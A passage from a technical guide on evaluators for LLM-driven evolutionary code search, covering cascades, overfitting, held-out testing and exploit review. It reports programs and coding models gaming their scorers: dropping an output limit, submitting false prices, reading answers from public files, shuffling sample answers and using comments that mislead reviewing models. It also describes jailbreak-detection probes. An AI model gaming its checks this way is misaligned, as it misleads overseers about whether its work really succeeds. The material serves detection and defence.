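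Comparing programs that stopped at different stages can put them in the wrong order. For example, each stage might score a packing program by its sum of radii as a fraction of the best known sum, and the first stage, with 5 circles, might have a threshold of 0.95. Program A scores 0.94 and stops. Program B scores 0.97, goes on to 26 circles and scores 0.80 there. B did better on the only test used for both programs, but A ranks first if B's later score replaces its earlier one (0.94 to 0.80) or if B's two scores are averaged (0.94 to 0.885).

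The error also makes A a parent more often than B. A child of A that improves enough to pass the first stage will probably rank below A because it passed, so selection favours programs that narrowly fail the easy first stage.

A flag worth 1 for running without a crash has the same effect when the system averages metrics. A program that earns the flag and goes no further averages 1, while one that also scores 0.6 on a real test averages 0.8.

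One repair is to add the number of stages passed to the score from the last stage reached, with each stage's score kept below 1. A then has 0.94 and B has 1.80, so no candidate can gain by stopping early. Another is to keep candidates that don't complete every stage out of the population. *OpenEvolve* has an optional `admit` function that lets the user decide which candidates enter, although it can't reject the initial program. Either repair makes a false rejection in an early stage more harmful, because a good program that stops there will have few descendants or none.

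### How errors combine

A good candidate has to pass every stage, so false rejections accumulate. If each stage accepts a good candidate 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, 73 percent of good candidates pass three stages and 35 percent pass ten.

A larger search makes up for wrongly rejected programs only if the rejections are random, but small tests tend to reject the same kind of program every time. For example, one method might take n² steps on a problem of size n, and another 100 n log₂ n steps. At n = 100, the second takes almost seven times as many steps as the first, so a small test would reject it. At n = 100,000, it takes one sixtieth as many.

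Testing with few seeds is risky for a similar reason. A program that finds a record on one seed in 20 has an 81 percent chance of finding none in a first stage with four seeds. One success is enough to set a mathematical record, so this program may be the most valuable in the population.

Gorantala and colleagues found that a quick test can also measure the wrong thing. In their field, speeding up one operation often does little to shorten the whole computation, because moving data between chips takes up the time saved. They therefore scored candidates by the running time of the complete module, even when only a few of its parts were evolving.

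An exploit, too, must pass every stage. If 1 percent of bad candidates could fool each test, and the tests failed independently, one in a million would fool all three. A search with 10,000 candidates would then probably produce none. But independence is a strong assumption. The chance of fooling three tests is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

where p₂ is the share that fool the second test among candidates that have already fooled the first, and p₃ is the share that fool the third among those that have fooled both. If all three packing tests call the same overlap function, and that function accepts NaN values, then p₂ and p₃ are 1. The search would produce about 100 exploits that pass the whole cascade, no fewer than if it had only one test.

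Score-based thresholds make this worse. A legitimate candidate may fall just short of a threshold that an exploit with an inflated score clears easily. If only the top tenth of candidates advance to the next stage, each exploit that advances also takes a place from a legitimate program.

Every finished candidate has passed the last test, so a cascade that ends with an exact check cannot accept an invalid packing, even if the earlier stages are inaccurate. Inaccurate early stages can still waste time and fill the population with candidates that never reached the exact check.

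### Partial credit and the final gate

Partial credit can make a hard problem feasible. Suppose a program has five faults, and each new version has a 10 percent chance of fixing any given fault. If the evaluator rewards only a fully correct program, the search has to fix all five at once, which happens about once in 100,000 attempts. Rewarding each repair lets the search fix the faults one at a time, which takes about 50 attempts even in a fixed order.

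However, the number of tests passed can be a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. Suppose a packing evaluator checks that a program finishes in time, returns a list, keeps its circles inside the square, avoids overlaps and returns 26 circles. A program that returns an empty list fails only the last test and scores 0.8. An excellent packing with one tiny overlap also scores 0.8, so the two programs would be equally likely to become parents, even though the first places no circles.

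Google's advice to measure how far a candidate is from satisfying a constraint would separate these two, but invalid programs could still become parents. Ranking them all below the valid ones makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. Under CodeEvolve's rule for choosing parents by rank, if the top program in a population of ten is the only valid one, it has a 34 percent chance of being the next parent, so 66 percent of parents would be invalid.

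Giving partial credit to invalid programs is reasonable early in a search, when there may be no valid program to build on. Later, it uses most of the budget on programs that may never become valid. A user could give partial credit until the population contains enough valid programs and then stop admitting invalid ones.

Some searches don't need partial credit. Gorantala and colleagues started from well-optimised code that already worked, so small edits had a fair chance of keeping it correct. They rewarded only candidates that passed every correctness and security check, and scored those by running time. For one encryption scheme, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate's code on them, and compared the decrypted results with the expected answers. For another, it used a hidden set of test cases. Any change to the encryption settings had to preserve a standard level of security.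 With 100 chips running tests in parallel, the search made one central operation 2.5 times as fast within 24 hours, and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

When a search needs partial credit, the graded score should determine only which programs become parents, and a separate gate that gives no partial credit should determine which results people accept. The gate should have its own code so that it doesn't share the cascade's flaws. It should also repeat the early checks at full size, since a program that returns a valid packing of 5 circles may return an invalid one for 26.

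A program can pass a strict gate and still fail on inputs the gate doesn't test. The largest gain in the encryption work came from removing a conversion between number formats, which almost halved the running time. The change is safe because the numbers lie between 0 and 255, and bf16, the 16-bit format already in use, can represent all of those exactly, though not 257. If a later version of the surrounding code produced larger numbers, the faster program could return wrong results, and tests limited to the current range would miss the error. Gorantala and colleagues have a programmer review the best candidate before adding it to the library, because automatically proving that the old and new code always agree remains an unsolved problem.

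## Whether results hold beyond the tested cases

An evaluator can check every circle in a packing of 26, but it can't check an evolved bin-packing rule as completely, because people will run the rule on inputs that were not part of the search. There are 10^10,000 possible sequences of 5,000 items with whole-number sizes from 1 to 100, and FunSearch's evaluator scored one of its rules on five of them. The strength of that evidence depends on where the five sequences came from and how closely they resemble the ones the rule will be used on.

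Rerunning the same cases reveals noise, and testing on held-out cases, which play no part in the search, reveals overfitting. Neither check reveals an unrepresentative test set when the held-out cases come from the same source, because the program can do well on both sets and do poorly only on inputs from other sources.

### FunSearch's bin-packing rules

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. Best Fit, a standard rule designed by people, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch evolved a function that scores the bins, and a fixed skeleton puts each item in the highest-scoring bin with enough room. The skeleton guarantees a valid packing, so the only uncertainty is how many bins the program will use.

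Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one rule on 20 instances of 120 items, with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100 and bins of capacity 150. They evolved another on five instances of 5,000 items, with bins of capacity 100. Those item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling problems, and averaged about 40. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran both rules on test instances from the same two distributions. They measured the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound, which is the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin:

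| Item sizes | Items per instance | Best Fit | FunSearch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 120 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| Even spread | 250 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| Even spread | 500 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| Even spread | 1,000 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull | 1,000 | 4.63 | 3.66 |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.14 | 0.69 |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.00 | 0.37 |

These results show no sign of overfitting. Both rules beat Best Fit, and by a wider margin on instances larger than those used in the search. The Weibull instances need roughly 400, 2,000 and 4,000 bins, so the evolved rule wasted about 15, 14 and 15 bins, while Best Fit's waste rose with the number of items from about 19 bins to 160.

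The rule for evenly spread sizes scores each bin by the gap that the item would leave. Gaps of up to 7 get the highest scores, but gaps from 8 to 20 score lower than larger ones. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 50 units free and another has 110. Best Fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which nothing can fill because the smallest item is 20. The evolved rule puts it in the second bin and leaves the 50 units free for an item that fits closely. A longer sequence is more likely to contain such an item, which would explain why the rule's advantage grows.

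Those thresholds suit one range of sizes. In a bin of capacity 10,000, nearly every gap is larger than 20, so nearly all bins get the same score. If ties go to the earliest bin, the failure is tolerable, because the rule then acts like First Fit, an older rule that puts each item in the first bin with room.

The Weibull rule did much worse when Sim and colleagues tested ten rules on 6,064 instances from 12 other datasets. Best Fit came first overall, and the rule for evenly spread sizes second. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset and used on average 113 percent more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85 percent for Best Fit.

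Part of the cause is that the rule's formula adds terms with different powers of the item size and the free space. Switching from centimetres to millimetres multiplies every size by ten without changing the packing problem. But one term of the formula grows tenfold and another shrinks to a tenth, so the rule may pack the items differently. The rule's last step also subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the program's list, so a decision can depend on the order in which the program happens to store the bins. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) calls this step arguably the most opaque part of the rule.

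The rule may also have done worse because the instances were small. If it still wastes about 15 bins when there are only 200 items, that is 19 percent of the 80 bins those items need. But instance size can't be the whole explanation, because the rule also came last on a dataset with a million items per instance, where item sizes follow a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

The results on the original test set were correct, but the set did not represent bin packing in general. A warehouse whose items match the training distribution would use about 3.5 percent fewer bins for 5,000 items, but one with other items should keep Best Fit.

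Overfitting can be hard to identify afterwards, as a further experiment by Sim and colleagues shows. They retuned the constants in the rule for evenly spread sizes, using five new instances from the same distribution. On instances of 1,000 items, the retuned rule's excess was 5.16 percent, up from 2.47 percent and slightly worse than Best Fit. The tuning may have overfitted the five instances, or it may never have found constants as good as the evolved ones. The scores on those five instances would show which explanation is right, but the published comparison doesn't include them.

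### Sizes missing from the score

Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode for the tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which allows exactly one uncovered square in each row and column. They told the model that the program had to work for every n × n grid, but scored the program only on grids where n was a perfect square, such as 25 or 36.

AlphaEvolve found the minimum number of tiles for every size n that is a perfect square. Some of its programs built the right pattern directly, while others produced a working solution without encoding the principle behind it. One program, run on every n, gave optimal results for some of the other sizes and inconsistent results for the rest.

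The score did not reward better results for sizes that are not perfect squares. For those sizes, the minimum is also n + 2√n − 3, rounded up, while an easy construction uses 2n − 2 tiles. At n = 2,024, a program using the easy construction would need 4,046 tiles instead of 2,111 but lose no points. A single held-out case at n = 2,024 would reveal this problem, which testing more perfect squares would miss. The Olympiad asked about n = 2,025, which is a perfect square, so the program found the construction that the original question needed.

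The group found that AlphaEvolve's programs generalised better when the system received earlier solutions only for small n. They suggest that less data encourages more fundamental ideas.

Larger sizes can also reverse a trend, as they did in another of the group's problems, the sum-product problem. For a set A of N numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members, and A·A the set of all products of two members. The problem is to find how small the larger of these two sets can be. The group worked in arithmetic modulo a prime p, with N close to √p, where mathematicians already knew examples in which the larger set has about N^(3/2) members. The group scored each program by the exponent it achieved, averaged over several primes.

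For primes near a billion, where N is about 32,000, AlphaEvolve found sets with an exponent slightly below 3/2. If that had continued for larger primes, it would have been a new theorem. The group had Deep Think analyse the program, then studied the construction themselves and concluded that the improvement came from the small size of N. The construction resembles an older one for ordinary whole numbers, whose exponent has the form

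2 − c/ln(ln N)

With an illustrative value of c = 1.2, the exponent is 1.49 at N = 32,000 but 1.64 at N = 10^12. A construction can therefore beat 3/2 at the tested sizes and be clearly worse than 3/2 at larger ones.

Testing on held-out primes of about the same size would have supported the wrong conclusion. A useful test would need sets with about a trillion members, which is impractical, so the question required mathematical analysis. Georgiev and colleagues advise caution whenever a quantity is expected to approach its limiting behaviour this slowly.

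### Searching for inputs where evolved programs fail

In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for inputs on which 30 evolved programs would perform badly. They took the highest-scoring program from each combination of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram), two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five tasks from computer systems research. The tasks were ordering database transactions, balancing load across a language model's experts, sending data between clouds, arranging database rows for a language model to read, and placing models on GPUs.

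The method compares each evolved program with the human-written program it started from. A parser extracts the adjustable parts of a workload from the evaluator's code, such as the number of GPUs, and a language model infers which values are valid. The original program must run successfully on sample workloads, which guards against impossible inputs. Four agents then alter workloads, each looking for one kind of failure: a crash or invalid result, a longer running time, higher memory use or a worse solution. The system runs both programs and records how often each line of the evolved one executes. It favours workloads that produce new execution patterns, so that the agents don't keep finding the same fault.

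The agents found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 involved running time, 11 memory, seven crashes or invalid results, and six worse solutions. All six evolved programs for placing models on GPUs had at least one weakness. Random tests, two other standard testing methods and a single general-purpose agent found no cases of worse solutions within six hours, so an ordinary set of random held-out cases might well have missed those cases too.

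A program that balances work across experts illustrates two of these failures. It makes extra copies of busy experts to divide their work. The original version assigns one copy at a time, always to the expert with the most work per copy. The evolved version ranks the experts once and assigns up to 20 copies from that list. With eight experts and 288 places for copies, the list has only eight entries, and the evolved version crashes when it looks for a ninth.

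The shortcut can also balance the work badly without crashing. Suppose three experts have loads of 100, 30 and 20, with three extra copies to assign. The original method gives all three to the busiest expert, which reduces its load per copy to 25 and leaves a maximum load per copy of 30. A single ranked list gives one extra copy to each expert and leaves a maximum of 50.

Slower programs were the most common problem. To place M models on G GPUs, the original program takes about M × G steps. OpenEvolve's version compares every GPU with all the others for each model, which takes about M × G² steps, or roughly 100 times as many with 100 GPUs. Engram's version grew from 45 lines to 456 and runs repeated rounds of local improvement. The evaluator for this task scored the placement but not the time needed to compute it, so the slowdown reflects an incomplete objective as much as poorly chosen test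 cases.

The count of 49 doesn't measure how often these programs would fail in use. That number depends on how large a slowdown qualifies as a weakness, and a valid workload may be one that nobody runs. Established rules also lose on some inputs. Sim and colleagues searched for bin-packing instances that only one of their ten rules would win, and found 100 such instances for each of nine rules. Best Fit therefore loses on hundreds of these instances, but it is still the best general choice. The size of a loss and the likelihood of the input matter more than whether a bad case exists.

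### Noise and exploits in the search for Gemini's probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Starting from a working design, AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 variants, scored by a weighted error rate on validation data separate from the data used to train each probe.

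Probe training starts from random numbers, so the same design can give different error rates each time. The search could therefore lower its measured error by keeping designs that scored well by chance. Kramár and colleagues believe this caused much of the large early drop in the search's error, and the final designs improved less on test data than on the search score. They reduced the noise by having the evaluator train each design several times with different random seeds. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation of the noise but requires four times as much training. They also simulated a simplified AlphaEvolve run to judge whether further repeats would be worthwhile.

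Some of the improvement was real, since the weighted test error in the main comparison fell from 3.53 percent for the starting design to 2.53 percent for the final evolved one. The largest change was on attacks hidden in very long prompts, where the share the probe missed fell from 88 to 5 percent. But the share of known jailbreaks (prompts altered to get around safeguards) that it missed rose from 2.4 to 11.3 percent, and the search score did not include these. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search isn't optimising, which can reveal changes like this.

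Held-out cases can't reveal an exploit if the evaluator makes the same mistake on them. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for a model that writes jailbreaks for testing their probes. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a success. Such long jailbreaks would have crashed the servers on new test prompts too. The group changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure. With AlphaEvolve's improved instructions, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20 to 26 percent.

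### When held-out cases become part of the search

A held-out set gives an unbiased result only for a program chosen without it. Suppose a team has 100 programs that are all correct 80 percent of the time, and tests each on the same 400 held-out cases. The measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or two percentage points. If the programs make their errors independently, the best of the 100 will score about 85 percent on average, through the same selection effect that inflates the winner's score in a search. On 400 new cases it will score about 80 percent. Using 40,000 held-out cases would reduce the false gain from five points to half a point. Programs that make similar errors would also produce a smaller gain.

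In the probe study, Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds, chose the seed with the lowest loss (a measure of error) on validation data, and reported its loss on separate test data. For one design, the chosen seed had a test loss of 0.025, while the best seed on the test data had 0.019. Reporting 0.019 would have meant using the test data to select the seed, and some of the apparent improvement would have been luck.

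Bin-packing studies differ widely in how they separate their data. *QUBE* (2024) reports running its search directly on the test instances of the four standard datasets with evenly spread item sizes, so those datasets have no held-out cases. *X-evolve* (2025) generates separate training and validation sets. For Weibull sizes, each set has five instances of 5,000 items, and the final tests go up to 100,000 items. This lets researchers choose among programs on the validation set and save the test set for the winner.

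People can also pass information from the held-out cases to the search. Kramár and colleagues describe a typical cycle in which people run a small search, look at the held-out results, find out why those results lag behind the search score, fix the evaluator and run a larger search. This is a sensible way to find faults, but after several rounds the held-out cases have influenced the evaluator, so the final program needs to be tested on cases that played no part in the fixes.

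Their search used some of the long prompts reserved for testing in the main comparison. They argue that this did not significantly contaminate the results, partly because the evolved design also performed well with a different language model and different data. On that data, it did about as well as the starting design. But those datasets don't include a shift to much longer prompts, so the test can't confirm the gain on long prompts.

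Adversarial tests lose some of their value in the same way when the evolutionary search uses them to select programs. Zhou and colleagues first warned the model in the prompt about the four kinds of weakness, but the evolved programs still had weaknesses of every kind. They then ran 100 rounds of their adversarial search on each new candidate and penalized any that failed by 100 points. The final programs had no weaknesses that the adversarial search could find. Because that search had helped select the programs, a clean result from a different tool would be stronger evidence.

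This protection removed much of the original gain on some tasks. The improvement over the human-written program fell from about 50 percent to 4 percent for ordering transactions, and from 20 percent to zero for placing models on GPUs. For balancing experts, the improvement rose from 12 to 21 percent. The rise may be chance, since two runs of an evolutionary search can differ considerably, but the result shows that a program can pass the adversarial tests and still score well.

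### Checks before production use

Testing a program on new random cases is the easiest check, and it works however complicated the program is. If a program passes 300 new cases drawn at random, its failure rate on such cases is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a program that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049. This bound applies only to inputs from the same source. It also does not rule out rare failures, which may be acceptable in a packing rule but not in a processor.

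Google used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers. According to the white paper by Novikov and colleagues, the search scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it across Google's data centers after it beat the existing rule. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. Testing on later data is stricter than testing on a random held-out part of the old data, because later data includes some of the change that the rule will face. Workloads will keep changing, so the rule may need new tests.

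AlphaEvolve searched for a faster version of a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The team collected real input sizes and used half in the search and half for testing. AlphaEvolve changed only how the kernel divides the matrices into blocks, which left the mathematical operation the same, so new tests were needed only to check the speed. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average.

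When AlphaEvolve rewrote code for attention, a central operation in language models, the evaluator compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips. The change had to preserve the circuit's original behaviour, and the chip's designers confirmed that it was correct. A circuit with two 8-bit inputs has only 65,536 possible input combinations, so a computer can test them all. With two 32-bit inputs, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, and testing them all would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests per second. Larger circuits therefore need a proof that the old and new versions are equivalent.

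A proof of equivalence covers rare and adversarial inputs as well as common ones, but it makes sense only if the new program should return the same answers as the old one. A better packing or scheduling rule has to make different decisions. People can still prove some of its properties, for example that it never overfills a bin, but its average performance depends on the inputs it will receive.

For some tasks, a system can run both the original program and the evolved one and use the better result. A system that places models on GPUs can do this by comparing the two placements. If it stops the evolved program after a fixed time and uses the original's placement whenever the evolved program times out or crashes, the chosen placement can't score worse than the original's, and the extra delay is limited. Online bin packing doesn't allow this, because each item must go into a bin before anyone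 knows which rule would have done better.

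## Review by people and by other models

Nobody can list every exploit before a search begins. People usually discover an exploit by looking at a candidate that scores surprisingly well, so a robust evaluator is often the product of several failed runs. The repair cycle has five steps:

1. Run the search briefly.
2. Inspect the best candidates.
3. Find out why any suspicious candidate scores so well.
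4. Change the evaluator to close the gap.
5. Restart the search.

The researchers behind *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* went through this cycle. In their final test, the evolved rules had to discard 88 percent of a language model's stored entries. Two runs produced rules that scored 95.6, while the model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. The researchers found this suspiciously close, checked which entries the rules kept, and found that they kept all of them. The original program ended with this line:

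```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The function reorders the entries so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those k. The evolved programs had lost these five characters and returned every entry. The researchers made the evaluator check the number of entries kept, restored `[-k:]` and tested both rules again. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6. A program that discards nothing scores well however it ranks the entries, so the exploit had also stopped the search from favoring good rankings.

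The same five characters disappeared in a later run, this time from a function outside the marked block. OpenEvolve's default prompt did not mention the markers, and its editing step accepted changes anywhere in the file. The researchers propose rejecting edits outside the block and checking the output at every stage of the cascade. An output check catches any program that keeps too many entries, including those that a search for the missing characters would miss.

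### Old scores after a repair

After someone repairs the evaluator, the database contains scores from both versions. Suppose the first version of a packing evaluator gave 26 circles stacked in the middle of the square a score of 13. The repaired version will never give a valid packing much more than 2.636. If the database keeps the old score, the exploit stays at the top for the rest of the search, and the prompts keep including it as the best example.

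Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Their programs decide whether a request may carry out a protected action, and language models edit the programs to reduce the work they do. One way to do this is to store a permission and check it again only when the user's access token changes. Partway through, the researchers introduced permissions that someone could withdraw without changing the token, and added tests for them. This left the database with the same mixture of old and new scores that repairing an exploit does, although here the tests changed because the rules had changed.

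The experiment covered 48 searches using components of OpenEvolve and another evolutionary system. With the old scores, 22 searches still selected an unsafe program after 60 edits, although each of their databases contained a correct one. After Zhang and colleagues recomputed the scores, no search selected an unsafe program. On separately composed tests, the number of unsafe programs fell from 25 to 3. All 22 failures under the old scores came from searches using GPT-5.6 Sol, and none from searches using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

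A related experiment with 72 searches applied the new tests only to the programs chosen as parents. The final selection still used old scores and picked an unsafe program in 22 cases, so both parent selection and final selection need current scores.

Rescoring 10,000 programs at 100 seconds each takes 278 hours of computing time. If the repair can only lower scores, the system can find the best program sooner by rescoring programs in order of their old scores, highest first, and stopping when the best new score is at least as high as the next old one. For example, if the old scores are 13, 2.61 and 2.60, the first program might turn out to be invalid and the second might keep its 2.61. Rescoring can stop there, because no remaining program can score above 2.60. The remaining programs may still include exploits with ordinary scores, so the system should rescore each one before using it as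 a parent.

Discarding the whole population loses good ideas but also removes the exploit's code. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways to recover from 42 failed programs. Editing the original program restored safety more often than editing the failed one, although the advantage varied between models. This favours restarting from the initial program when an exploit has spread widely.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

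*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems. They created more than 2,300 experiments in three months, or about 200 each. The Google DeepMind researchers interviewed them after three to four weeks of use and analysed the experiment logs and messages from a shared discussion channel.

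The researchers call exploits a frequent failure pattern. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another had found the redefined list. Participants also said that closing the loopholes was a lot of work.

The interface offered two checks before launch. One was a test run, in which the user ran the starting program and the evaluator in a sandbox and looked at the resulting scores and pictures. A test run reveals many setup mistakes within minutes, while a full search can take thousands of model calls over several days. But the starting program is usually simple and doesn't exploit the evaluator, so the test run won't show how the evaluator responds to an exploit.

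The second check is a critique agent, a language model that scans the setup for ways to exploit it. Its prompt lists exploit patterns the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. The researchers describe it as effective at identifying common exploits before a search, but report that exploits remained common during searches. Both can be true because a list of known patterns gives little protection against new ones.

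Participants often launched an exploratory run, watched its progress and then restarted a modified version. One participant working on a matrix problem started with short runs and ended with runs of several days. Early mistakes waste little time in short runs, but rare exploits often don't appear in them, so long runs need inspection too. Participants typically checked their long runs every day or every few days.

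Repairs also caused problems. Participants accumulated dozens of slightly different experiments and struggled to tell them apart. One reported that asking the setup assistant to update a single function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". A sensible precaution is to save every known exploit and several known good solutions, then run each new version of the evaluator on all of them.

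The study does not report how many of the 2,300 experiments contained an exploit, how many exploits the critique agent caught or missed, or how often it raised a false alarm. It also had no comparison group working without the agent. The researchers built the interface themselves and acknowledge that evidence for their tools' effectiveness is limited. Participants had no strict limits on computing, so people with less computing power may work differently.

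### Warning signs

An AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs, some with more than 1,000 lines. Reviewers therefore start with signs they can check without reading code.

The easiest way to detect an invalid score is a single comparison with a proven bound. If the theorem is right and applies to the score, this check never gives a false alarm. For example, the absurd scores that Ishibashi and colleagues recorded for 26 circles exceed the proven limit of 2.877.

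On many open problems, the known bounds are too far apart to expose an evaluator's errors. One problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied asks how strongly a non-negative function must overlap with a reflected copy of itself. Before their work, mathematicians knew that the best constant lay between 1.28 and 1.50992. Every function gives an upper limit on the constant, so the search looks for a function that gives a limit below 1.50992. If a faulty evaluator returned 1.35, the result would look like an enormous improvement, and the known lower bound would not rule it out. Bounds close enough to expose small errors would leave little for a search to improve.

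Practical tasks often have no proven bound, but reviewers can use a natural comparison instead. In one case, a compressed memory scored 95.6 against 95.7 for an uncompressed one. Such a close match was a good reason to investigate, even though no theorem rules it out.

Scores usually rise quickly and then flatten, so a large late jump is also a reason to read the program. In the memory-management search, the promising program from iteration 1,073 scored 90.7, and the exploit from iteration 1,264 scored 95.6. Real discoveries can cause jumps too, as when OpenEvolve's packing program first called a numerical optimiser, so a jump alone doesn't justify rejecting a program.

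Very small gains may also be due to chance or rounding error, and participants in the Google DeepMind study checked for this. A series of new records needs a strict check if the total gain is smaller than the evaluator's tolerance could produce.

Many different programs with exactly the same high score can be another sign of an exploit. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. In the worst run on scheduling database transactions, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Ties can also have a legitimate cause, such as many programs reaching the true optimum.

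Participants in the Google DeepMind study relied heavily on the constructed objects and pictures of them. In a picture, a reviewer can immediately see that 26 circles are stacked on top of one another or that an octagon has shrunk to two points. An overlap of 10^−6 is too small to see, since it is a thousandth of a pixel when the unit square is 1,000 pixels wide.

When a program's output can't be drawn, a simple count may help. The best transaction program that Oved and colleagues found scored about five times as high as programs sampled without evolution, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. After they required all 300, the advantage shrank to 2 percent. They limited this audit by rerunning a candidate only if its score would beat the best score that had already passed, so they reran about six of the 200 candidates in each run.

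Odd explanations in the code are weaker evidence. Kramár and colleagues noticed comments about "Holographic Attention" in programs from late in their AlphaEvolve run. They think the likely cause was an instruction in the prompt to suggest crazy ideas.

### An agent that reviews every candidate

People can't inspect every candidate before it becomes a parent, but a language model can. In Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, the evaluator scores each candidate, then a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Candidates it flags can't become parents. This reviewer always used GPT-5.1-codex-mini, even when the stronger GPT-5.2-codex wrote the candidates.

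The group tested the reviewer on one problem, the packing of 26 circles. Each configuration had two runs and a budget of 40 million tokens. In some configurations, the agents writing candidates could also consult a database of past attempts:

| Model writing candidates | Past attempts | Best score with reviewer | Best score without | Candidates with reviewer | Candidates without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
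| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 |

The scores without the reviewer exclude any above 3. On this measure, the reviewer never improved the result. Scores were equal in one comparison and lower with the reviewer in the other three. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer helped the stronger model, but the table supports this only in that the reviewer kept absurd scores out of the database. With two runs per configuration, the differences could be due to chance.

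Reviewing used tokens that could have gone to generating new candidates, and with the stronger model the search produced about a quarter fewer. The weaker model produced no flagged exploits, so reviewing its candidates used tokens without any benefit.

The group reports how many candidates the reviewer flagged, but not how many flags were wrong or how many exploits it missed. The stronger model wrote about 1,800 candidates under review, and none that scored above 3 got through, so the reviewer missed no blatant exploit. But if a tolerance explains the suspiciously high 2.63599, the reviewer passed a packing with tiny overlaps, which are hard to spot by reading code but easy to find with strict arithmetic.

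Rejecting every score above 2.877 would have stopped the blatant exploits with almost no effort. A reviewing agent would be more valuable on problems without a useful bound, but the experiment did not include such a problem.

### Can candidates come to satisfy the reviewer?

A reviewing model is another evaluator that makes mistakes. If its verdict decides which candidates can become parents, the search will favour candidates that pass review, including exploits that the reviewer misses. Suppose a search produces 29 exploits and the reviewer has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 95 percent. The children of that exploit inherit the code that the reviewer missed, so the reviewer will probably miss it again. The miss rate for that family of programs may be close to 100 percent.

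A candidate program's comments and explanations can also influence a reviewer. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models missed some exploits because they accepted the coding agent's account of its work. In an evolutionary search, a misleading comment could persist across generations because it helps an exploit pass review. Removing comments and explanations before the review would reduce this risk.

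The pressure is stronger when the verdict also trains the model that writes the code. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes models that learned to shuffle a sample answer and submit it as a solution. The researchers had another model, o3-mini, check each program before it ran and gave flagged programs a reward of −0.5. This penalty discourages only the exploits that o3-mini recognises.

The usual reply is that a reviewer, like a stage in a cascade, can help without being more accurate than the evaluator, as long as it fails on different candidates. A reviewer that misses half of the exploits still halves the number that get through, at least until the search generates new candidates from the ones it missed. A reviewer that misses the same exploits as the evaluator doesn't help. The argument also assumes that the reviewer can only reject candidates, not raise their scores.

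Oved and colleagues found an exploit that shows why checks should fail in different ways. The task was to plan cheap routes for sending data between clouds. The simulator calculated the cost from prices in the submitted plan, so a program could lower its calculated cost by submitting false prices. Rerunning the simulation gave the same false result. Comparing the plan with the actual network exposed the exploit. Both checks were ordinary code, but only the second used information that the program couldn't change.

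There is encouraging evidence that language models can review small programs. Vesper's reviewer used a weaker model than the one writing the code, but still flagged many candidates that the evaluator had accepted. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of exploits in programming problems, reports that GPT-5 raised one false alarm on unambiguous problems and had no known misses. However, many reviewing models missed exploits on a problem with an incorrect test case. Other researchers have found that models do substantially worse on larger collections of code.

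A flag can also be wrong. A review of 445 trials in *DarwinX* (2026) confirmed one shortcut, in which an agent had read the answer in a public file. It cleared another flagged program, which was fast because the agent had written a genuine compiled extension. Someone should examine a flag before discarding an unusually good candidate.

Adding a second language model as a reviewer may protect less than adding a different kind of check. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* found that models performed similarly and that the exploits they missed followed systematic patterns, which suggests that different models may miss the same kinds of exploits.

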